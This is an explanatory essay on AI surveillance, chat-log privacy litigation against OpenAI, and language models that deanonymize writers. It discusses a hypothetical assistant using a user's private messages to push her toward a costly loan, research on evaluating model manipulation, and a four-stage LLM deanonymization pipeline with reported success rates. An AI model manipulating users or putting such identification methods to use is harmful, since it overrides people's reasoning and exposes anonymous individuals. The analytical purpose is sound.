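# AI surveillance and the manipulation of human behaviour: privacy risks, safeguards and the difference between trusted and verifiably restrained systems

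## What the risk consists of, and what it means to restrain a system

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to gather and interpret records of what people say and do, such as chat logs, phone location histories, card payments and intercepted messages. Governments and companies have kept such records in bulk for decades, but they could read only a small part of them because people had to do the reading. Language models (AI systems trained on text that can read, write and reason in ordinary language) can read them far more cheaply. Many of these systems also talk with the people whose records they read. This raises a second worry, that a system with a detailed picture of someone might help to steer their behaviour.

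An invented user, Joan, has an assistant that can access her email, texts and calendar and has read ten years of her messages. Real products are close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that can organise a user's calendar and draft summaries in their email. Joan's messages reveal a quarrel with her sister, a biopsy result, her salary and several failed attempts to give up smoking. She can feel safe about this by relying on the assistant and the company behind it to behave well. Much less often, she or someone acting for her can instead check that they are unable to do the things she fears.

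### From records to influence

Four steps lead from Joan's messages to a change in what Joan does.

1. Collection: the company stores her messages.
2. Inference: a system draws conclusions that the messages do not state. Joan never wrote that her marriage was in trouble, but she has started writing late at night, and she has asked a friend for the name of a lawyer.
3. Prediction: from this the system estimates what she will do next, perhaps that she will move house within the year.
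4. Influence: someone acts on the estimate to change her behaviour. A lender might pay for the assistant to bring up its mortgages on evenings when she seems low.

Any of these steps can fail. Joan may have had the important conversations in person, leaving no record. She may need the lawyer for her mother's will. People who plan to move house often don't, and people ignore most advertising. Suppose, for illustration, that the records are good enough 90% of the time, the inference is then right 80% of the time, the prediction is right 50% of the time, and the attempt at influence works on one person in five. The whole chain would then succeed only about 7% of the time, but across a million users that would be some 72,000 people. There is still little evidence that anyone is achieving the last step at scale. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found limited evidence of malicious actors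 using AI to manipulate people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

The 7% is only the chance that the chain runs to its end, and Joan can be harmed well before that. A thief can steal the stored messages. People who know they are being watched also conform and censor themselves, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* (2026), and this can happen without anyone inferring anything about them. Joan's employer can learn of an illness from a correct inference, or fire her just as easily because of a wrong one. An insurer who predicts that she will start smoking again can raise her premium without any interest in changing her mind.

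Even a failed attempt to manipulate someone may count as a harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes "process harm" from "outcome harm". Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's ability to think a decision through, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their disadvantage. An assistant that tries to manipulate a user every day and fails causes no outcome harm, but anyone who cares about process harm will want to stop it on the first day. They can do so by examining the assistant's behaviour, without waiting for the user to suffer.

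### Surveillance and spying

Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying helps to explain what AI adds to collection and inference. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance would report where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy on them would report what they said. Computers made surveillance easy long ago, since phones routinely log locations and banks log payments. Spying remained laborious because, although anyone with the right equipment could tap a phone, a person still had to listen to the call and make sense of it.

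Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* argued in December 2023 that language models can summarise and sort conversations, so spying will soon no longer be limited by a shortage of people to listen. Suppose Joan has sent and received 100 short messages a day for ten years, at 20 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The total is 7.3 million tokens, or about five and a half million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need some 365 hours, or nine working weeks, to read them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million input tokens, so having it read Joan's messages would cost about $58. Reading the messages of a million people like Joan would cost about $58 million with the model, or take roughly 180,000 people working full-time for a year.

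Once a machine can read everything, whoever controls it can also search for what people did in the past. Bulk location data already lets an analyst look for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, which may point to a secret meeting. In Schneier's examples of spying, which go further, an analyst could find out who a person tells secrets to, or trace who passed on whose instructions. Camera footage is becoming searchable too. In a June blog post, Schneier (2026) says the new development is that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers.

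It is harder to say how much of this is already happening. The 2026 version of Schneier's argument still puts mass spying in the near future, in almost the same words as in 2023. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), an investigation by a campaign group, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. People outside the agencies probably cannot say this with more certainty.

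Schneier's argument is weak on errors. Schneier grants that AI systems miss things and get things wrong, and replies that humans do too. But one use Schneier lists is finding everyone who is plotting a crime. In a region of ten million people, 100 of them plotters, a system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand mistakes for each success. Human listeners also made mistakes, but there were so few listeners that agencies had reason to point them at people already under suspicion. Automated listening removes that reason to be selective, so the watchers may misunderstand many more people than before.

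There is no sharp line between surveillance and spying. If Joan's phone is at a cancer clinic every Tuesday morning, anyone who can see its location can guess that she is being treated for cancer without reading her messages.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Influence, the last of the four steps, takes several forms, some of them unobjectionable. Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. A friend who shows Joan crash-test results to talk her out of buying a certain car is persuading her, and Joan can look at the results and disagree. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's ability to reason. If Joan's mother wants a visit and sighs that this will surely be her last Christmas, she is manipulating Joan. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a seller winds back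 the mileage on a used car. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Coercion takes away a person's options but leaves their reasoning intact, as when a landlord threatens to change the locks unless Joan pays extra.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why the obvious candidates fail. One influential proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits an advertisement secretly timed to catch someone at a bad moment, but it doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Another proposal is that manipulation tricks people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. This also leaves out nagging, because a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking anybody. A third treats manipulation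 as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out trickery. Some philosophers have concluded that the word covers a loose family of cases with no single feature in common.

The encyclopedia also discusses a surgeon who can tell a patient either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate. The two statements are equivalent, yet some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has to use one or put one first, but the encyclopedia argues that this doesn't by itself justify picking the wording to steer the patient, even towards the better choice. It compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. An AI assistant is in the surgeon's position whenever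 it answers, since it has to phrase every answer somehow.

The assistant's knowledge of Joan makes the line harder to draw, because it can use the same fact for either purpose. Suppose her messages show that she panics about money in the last week of each month. The assistant could use this to remind her of a bill a few days early, or to offer her an expensive loan that week. Both are examples of personalisation, which means adapting a message to what is known about its recipient.

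How far manipulation could go depends partly on the skill of the manipulator, so some writers consider superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes social skills in his definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, so a system that excelled at physics but had poor social skills would not qualify. As of December 2026, the strongest public models can do some work at the level of leading specialists. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. They are not superintelligent, and when the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong reported in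 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

### What "trusted" means

Security engineers call any part of a system "trusted" if its failure would break your protection, whether or not it deserves confidence. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traces this usage through the history of the field and describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you". In the 1980s, engineers used a separate word, "trustworthy", for components that came with evidence that they would not fail. Gollmann complains that people have since confused the two terms, so the public takes "trusted computing" for a guarantee, when the phrase describes what people are relying on.

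Joan has to trust many parts of the system, including the company's servers, every employee who can log in to them, the phone's operating system and the language model itself. In *AI, Security, and Trust*, Schneier (2025) treats her trust that the company will not manipulate the system or use her information against her as a matter of policy, and her trust that no third party has hacked it as a matter of technology.

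A trusted system is one whose good conduct people rely on without being able to check it. A system is verifiably restrained when an outsider can check that it cannot do a specified thing, even if the system or its operator tries to. Evidence of good character is not enough, since a company with a spotless record can still change its mind. This kind of restraint also does not fit Schneier's division, because it would use technology against misuse by the company as well as against hackers. The restraint covers only the specified thing, so an assistant that provably cannot send Joan's messages to an advertiser may still be able to use them in many other ways.

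### Four kinds of restraint

Suppose Joan wants to be sure that nobody will use her messages to sell things to her. She could rely on four kinds of restraint, and it helps to ask who could break each one and who would notice.

The company can promise not to read Joan's messages, but it could break that promise at any time, as could a dishonest employee or a new owner. Joan would probably never find out, because reading a stored message leaves no trace on her phone. Google once used the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertising and then stopped. Schneier suspects that it stopped because the keyword data was too poor to be useful, and he expects Google to mine conversations once other companies start doing so. His account of the motive is a guess, but if it is right, Google's restraint depended on the data not being useful.

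A contract gives the company a financial reason to keep its terms. If the company breaks them, Joan can sue, but only if she discovers the breach and can prove it, and if the company hasn't used a clause in those terms to change them. A large business customer may negotiate the right to send in auditors, but Joan can't. The contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which excludes hackers and governments.

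A law applies even to people who never signed an agreement, and it can give a regulator the power to inspect. Companies may still break it if the fine is smaller than the profit, and legislatures can rewrite it or leave gaps in it. Privacy International finds that the British government, even when it regulates AI, continues to exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. If an exempt agency works in secret, there may be nobody to notice when it misuses AI.

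With a technical limit, the designers build the system so that the forbidden act doesn't work. Joan's messages might sit on the company's servers in encrypted form, with the only key on her phone, so that the assistant has to read them there. An employee who opened them on the servers would see only unreadable text. To break this limit, someone would have to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, or the company would have to send out a software update that secretly copies the key. Whether anyone would notice depends on the design. Outside experts need to be able to inspect the software, and if any of the work happens on the company's servers, they also need proof that the servers are running the software they inspected. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the computer's hardware, is one way to supply that proof. Without such a check, Joan has only the company's promise that the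 limit exists.

Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, compares four things that allow people to trust each other: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. In Schneier's view, laws and technology scale better than the other two. A company's promise rests mostly on morals and reputation, so it is likely to be weakest when the company has a billion users it doesn't know.

Technical limits do not remove the need for trust either. The checking ultimately depends on a component, often a chip, that nothing else checks. Gollmann quotes an industry glossary that defines such "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected, because their misbehaviour cannot be detected. A good design can leave Joan relying on fewer parts, whose makers have less to gain from her messages.

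The harm Joan may fear most is also one that technical limits handle poorly. An engineer can state "this data never leaves this machine" precisely and test it, but would find it much harder to do either for "this assistant never manipulates Joan". The assistant has to read her messages to be useful and has to phrase its advice somehow, and philosophers can't yet say exactly where manipulation begins. Limits on collection are therefore much easier to verify than limits on influence, and an assistant could pass every check on where her data goes and still manipulate her into taking the loan.

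## Chat logs: who can read what people tell ChatGPT

If Joan asks ChatGPT what her biopsy result means, her question goes to OpenAI's servers, where a model writes an answer and the company stores both. Over a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the company keeps tens of billions of their conversations.

A chatbot company may hold more than a user's conversations. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) reports a discussion among companies, academics and campaigners about what governments could ask these companies for, including whatever they have inferred about a user. If the user has connected an assistant to their email, workplace messages or browser, the data may also include private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. The records may therefore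 include information about people who have never used a chatbot. ChatGPT also keeps "saved memories", short notes about the user that it draws on in later chats. When OpenAI introduced these in 2024, deleting a chat did not delete the memories taken from it.

### Who can see the chats

Some of the people who can read ChatGPT conversations work for OpenAI. The company said in August 2025 that it sends conversations to a small team of human reviewers when users seem to be planning to harm others, and that the reviewers can ban accounts. Outside contractors may also read chats. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had agreed to terms that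 let the company disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

An AI company can match adverts to conversations itself, without letting advertisers read them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts it showed them, leaving out topics such as health and religion. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and promised to keep conversations private from advertisers.

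Companies also use chats to train new models, which can affect how long they keep the chats. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking ordinary users whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats for up to five years if users agreed, and for 30 days if they didn't. Google's 2025 rules for its Gemini chatbot let human reviewers read some conversations, which Google then kept for up to three years even if the user deleted their history. OpenAI lets users switch off training in their settings. These are all promises of the kind described earlier, which the companies can rewrite.

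The police can also ask for chat logs. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI's policy is to release what users have written only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas, which are generally easier to get. In one child-safety investigation, an anonymous suspect told an undercover officer about some of their ChatGPT prompts, and the government got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whose account they came from. The request was narrow and the case was serious, but a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably also list everyone who typed something similar. Pfefferkorn worries that the police will start asking for such lists.

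Something like this has happened with location data. Police began asking Google for every phone that had been in a given area at a given time, and these requests came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer answer them. This was a technical limit in the sense used earlier, and it blocked even requests backed by a warrant, which a policy of insisting on warrants couldn't do.

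### The order to keep deleted chats

When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, it disappears from their account at once. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company then erases the conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons. For several months in 2025, that exception applied to most deleted conversations.

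The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined the case. The publishers also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced their articles, and stored chats were the obvious place to look for proof. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep all chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

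Wang changed course on 13 May. Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all the output logs (its records of what ChatGPT produced for users) that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang's reasons were that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve this data without a court order, and that the publishers had suggested the number of deleted chats was significant.

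OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost in June. Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). But Joan would delete the question about her biopsy because it is embarrassing, and most deletions are probably more like hers than like an infringer's. Still, a court can order evidence preserved without believing that most of it will matter.

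The order affected people using the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, but not large organisations on its Enterprise and Edu plans. It also made no difference to businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI does not log their prompts or answers.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. It says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored chats. If an American deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI may therefore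 still have a copy long after the 30 days ran out.

OpenAI's deletion promise always had an exception for legal duties, so the company hadn't broken it. But a user couldn't have known in 2024 that a newspaper's copyright claim would trigger that exception. A court order can override a deletion promise, and the only reliable protection is to have no stored copy when the order arrives. Zero data retention meets that condition, but customers have to trust OpenAI to honour it. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple has tried to build a system that outsiders can check.

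### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The publishers' second dispute with OpenAI was about which chats it had to hand over, and much of the argument concerned the size of the sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then settled for 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers. The sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so OpenAI did not have to produce the chats it had been forced to keep.

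In October the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and provide only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, while the publishers wanted all 20 million. Wang sided with the publishers in November, and OpenAI took its objection to Stein.

OpenAI (2025) made a strong argument that almost all the chats were irrelevant. The publishers had asked for chats related to their content, and they estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to qualify, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include letters to partners, questions about immigration status and worries about money, written by people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI cited an earlier dispute over chats with an automated weight-loss coach, in which a judge had ordered the parties to use search terms to find the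 relevant ones.

It also argued that removing names would not be enough. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two reporters worked out who one of them was from what she had searched for. The reporters worked for The New York Times. (Language models can now identify some anonymous writers from their text, which makes the worry more serious.)

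The publishers replied that they needed the logs both to find copied articles and to test OpenAI's defences, as eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports. One defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission under American copyright law. If OpenAI says that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that don't compete with newspapers, an ordinary chat about a recipe is evidence too. Working out how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires counting the chats that contain no copied text.

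The publishers also refused to rely on search terms. According to OpenAI, they said negotiating the terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) suggests a more general reason, which is that when one side controls the search tools, the other can't tell whether the results are complete. That left the publishers in much the same position as Joan. They could trust OpenAI or check for themselves, and in this case their checking reduced users' privacy.

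Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had properly weighed users' privacy, which was protected in three ways. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order already limited what the publishers could do with the evidence. He also found that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to fair use, and that no rule requires a judge to choose the least intrusive method.

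OpenAI had relied most on a 2010 appeal ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*. The financial regulator had sought thousands of wiretapped conversations in that case, and the appeal court held that it had no right to the irrelevant ones. Stein thought the comparison failed because those people had been recorded secretly, and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI had stored them lawfully. This reasoning could apply to almost everything people type into a website, including what Joan told ChatGPT about her biopsy, even though she never chose to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

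OpenAI complied. It says it masked personal information in the logs and provided them under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. The same 20 million conversations also went into the evidence for a parallel class action, under an order that OpenAI had opposed in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in two batches of 78 million and 10 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), so they are more likely to contain copied articles. Wang left the detailed reasons for a later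 opinion and told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details. Together the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that the publishers originally requested.

The publishers now say they were right not to trust OpenAI's searches. OpenAI had told the court that it compresses old logs, so it couldn't look for every mention of The New York Times without first decompressing billions of conversations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish the company, accusing it of hiding its ability to search its logs and training data. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable, according to the CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. These are accusations by opponents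 in a lawsuit, but if they are true, the difficulty of searching the archive protected users less than OpenAI suggested.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, concern one ChatGPT user, whereas the users' identities matter little in the copyright case. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence.

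OpenAI wanted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats kept secret. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of them released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). American court filings are normally public, so a party that wants secrecy has to give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, the Canadian police hadn't asked for secrecy, and the province had opposed it. Corley held back conversations containing practical advice about weapons and explosives.

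OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that restricts when companies may disclose the electronic communications they hold for their users. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company had not shown that the Act covered the shooter's second account either. Because the finding was only that OpenAI hadn't proved its point, OpenAI or another company could argue it better in a later case.

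There is a decent case that the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn points out that American courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website's computer as electronic communications for over 20 years, which suggests that a "communication" doesn't need a person at each end. The courts have also counted the words someone types into a search engine as "contents", which the Act protects most strongly, and a question to ChatGPT looks much the same. The federal agent who asked for the ChatGPT warrant cited the Act too, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

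Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses how the Act limits subpoenas to chatbot companies in civil cases. If Joan's marriage ended in court, her husband's lawyer might want her chats. Where the Act applies, the lawyer would generally have to seek them from Joan, who could object. Otherwise, the lawyer would have a better chance of getting them directly from OpenAI.

The lawsuits also push OpenAI to watch its users more closely. In August 2025, two months after the ban, the company said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The following spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. If courts decide that failing to report such an account is negligent, companies will have good reason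 to report more users on weaker evidence. They may also want users to prove their identity, since the shooter got round the ban by opening a second account.

Closer monitoring might save lives, and the families' complaint that somebody at OpenAI had seen enough to ban her is hard to dismiss. But even a low error rate would flag many innocent people, as in the search for plotters described earlier. Some would be novelists, teenagers saying something stupid, or people in distress who might stop confiding at all if the police turned up.

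### A privilege for AI conversations

VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A legal privilege keeps certain conversations out of evidence even when they are relevant. Courts accept losing this evidence because clients who feared exposure would hide things from their lawyers and get worse advice. People now ask chatbots about their health, debts and legal troubles, sometimes because they can't afford a professional. It seems odd that people who can pay for a lawyer should get secrecy as well as better advice.

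One problem with the comparison is that a lawyer who gossips about clients can lose their licence, while no licensing body oversees ChatGPT. Another is that privilege usually depends on keeping the conversation confidential. OpenAI has told a court that its users agreed to let it disclose their prompts to third parties, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that those prompts are privileged.

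A broad privilege could also protect OpenAI, because the chats in the copyright case and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are evidence about the company's own conduct. It could have kept ChatGPT's answers to the shooter from the families who are suing over them. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting only the user invoke the privilege, as only a client can with a lawyer, though they would still have to decide who could invoke it for a user who has died. They could also limit the privilege to medical, legal or emotional matters, but somebody would then have to read the chats to determine which ones qualify.

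Doctors and therapists can sometimes break confidentiality when a patient threatens somebody. An AI privilege would presumably need a similar exception, and a company could apply it only by monitoring what people say. Even a privilege without exceptions would restrict only what courts can demand. OpenAI could still train on Joan's question about her biopsy or use it to choose an advert, and a thief could still steal it.

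## Language models that identify anonymous writers

Removing names from records does little to protect privacy if the remaining details fit only one person. Re-identification means working out who such records belong to, and researchers first did it with tables of data. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, looked at a list of 54,805 voters in five American postcodes. Postcode, sex and date of birth can combine in 365,000 ways in those postcodes, so most of the voters probably had a combination nobody else shared. Anyone who found the same three details in a nameless medical record could look up the patient in the voter list. Nationally, Sweeney estimated that 87% of people were likely to be unique on those details, or 216 million of 248 million, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple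 Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with a later census and got 63%.

Film ratings can also identify people. Netflix released the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a public contest. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings, and roughly when the subscriber gave them, could often find the right record, even if a few of the ratings were wrong. This worked because hardly anyone else has watched the same mixture of films, especially if some of them are obscure. They found the records of some known users by comparing the data with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, and learned about those users' apparent political preferences.

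### From tables to ordinary text

Both attacks relied on data in tables, but most of what people write online is free text. Suppose Joan posts under a made-up name in a forum for people giving up smoking. She never states her city or her job, but she complains about a tram line, mentions a night shift and asks about nicotine gum before a biopsy. A patient reader could infer a lot about her from these details. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", which suggests Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which suggests an age. Researchers call inferring personal details in this way attribute inference, and language models are good at it.

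*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond inferring traits to naming people. The system it describes has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. For example, someone might have Joan's LinkedIn page and want to find her forum account.

In the extract stage, a language model summarises each account's posts as a short description of the writer. The search stage compares these descriptions with Joan's by meaning, so that "nurse" matches "works on a hospital ward", and produces a shortlist. This takes little enough computation to do for many thousands of accounts. In the reason stage, a more capable model examines the shortlist closely and picks one account or none. It would reject an account from the right city if the owner had the wrong profession. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker ignores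 matches below a chosen score.

The choice of cut-off is a trade-off between precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all true matches that it finds. With a higher cut-off, the system makes fewer wrong guesses but misses more of the people it could have identified.

### How many people it finds

Researchers can't easily check a guess about who an anonymous writer is. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles, then tested whether AI could match the profiles to the LinkedIn pages.

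In one test, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of 338 of these users and tried to find their real names. It correctly identified 226, a recall of 67% at 90% precision. In two small groups of Reddit users, it identified 52% and 25%.

A larger test used the four-stage system to match 987 LinkedIn pages against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method had a recall of 0.1%, while the new system reached 45.1%. Most of the gain came from the reason stage, since the search stage alone managed only 4.4%. The 45.1% figure is uncertain because, with 987 people, 99% precision allows only four or five wrong guesses, so one or two errors can change the result substantially. Elsewhere the paper gives a recall of 33% for the same precision and pool size.

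The system did much worse when it had less information. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two accounts each, one for the main film community and one for smaller film communities. Using only users' comments about films, the system matched the two accounts for 2.8% of users at 99% precision. About half of the users had mentioned just one film in both accounts. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of the users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

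Starting a new account may not help much either. When the researchers split 5,000 Reddit histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves, the system matched the halves of 38% of them at 99% precision.

Researchers have also tried to identify people whose names they did not know. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews with 24 scientists who seemed to mention published work and linked six of them to specific publications, at under 50 cents and about four minutes per interview. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and identified nine, with two more guesses that looked wrong. The researchers judged all of these matches themselves, because nobody has published the true names.

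Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 verifiable matches, or 3.4%.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is hard to reconcile with the AI interviewer's assurance to the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills.

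### When most people have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had a Hacker News account in the pool. Someone looking for Joan's secret account wouldn't know whether she had one, which greatly affects how much they should trust the answer.

If the system searches for 1,000 people who all have a match, with a recall of 45.1% and a precision of 99%, it makes about 451 right guesses and 5 wrong ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a match, it finds four or five of them. Assuming it still makes wrong guesses at the same rate, it also names about five people wrongly, so about half of its guesses are wrong. With 1 match in 1,000 people, it would make roughly ten wrong guesses for every right one.

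This assumes that the system is as likely to guess wrong about someone who has no match in the pool as about someone who has one. That may make the system look more accurate than it is, because when the right answer is in the pool, the system can pick it instead of a wrong one.

Lermen and colleagues put the same point in a formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of people who have a match and R is the recall. F is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and G is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account at all. The example above sets both F and G to about 0.0046. With π at 0.01, precision is about 50%.

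Their own analysis is more favourable to the attacker. They expanded the test with split Reddit histories by adding about 5,000 people who had no match, and measured F and G separately. They concluded that even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system could still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct, by raising the cut-off so that it answered only when its confidence was very high. The example kept the cut-off the same.

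That is a sensible thing for an attacker to do, but the evidence for the 9% is thin. To keep 90% precision with so few matches, the system can wrongly name only about one in a million of the people who have none. One mistake among 5,000 such people would be 200 times too many, so the result seems to depend on the system having made no mistakes about them. Even then, the true error rate could be, say, 1 in 5,000, which would produce about 22 wrong names for every right one.

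Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the test profiles were also easier to identify than real ones. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and they may leave more clues even after the obvious ones are removed. The researchers expect recall to be lower for more careful people, but see no reason why the rate of wrong guesses should rise. Even if they are right, precision would fall, because there would be fewer correct guesses and just as many wrong ones. If recall dropped to a tenth of its level in the LinkedIn test, precision would fall from 99% to about 91%.

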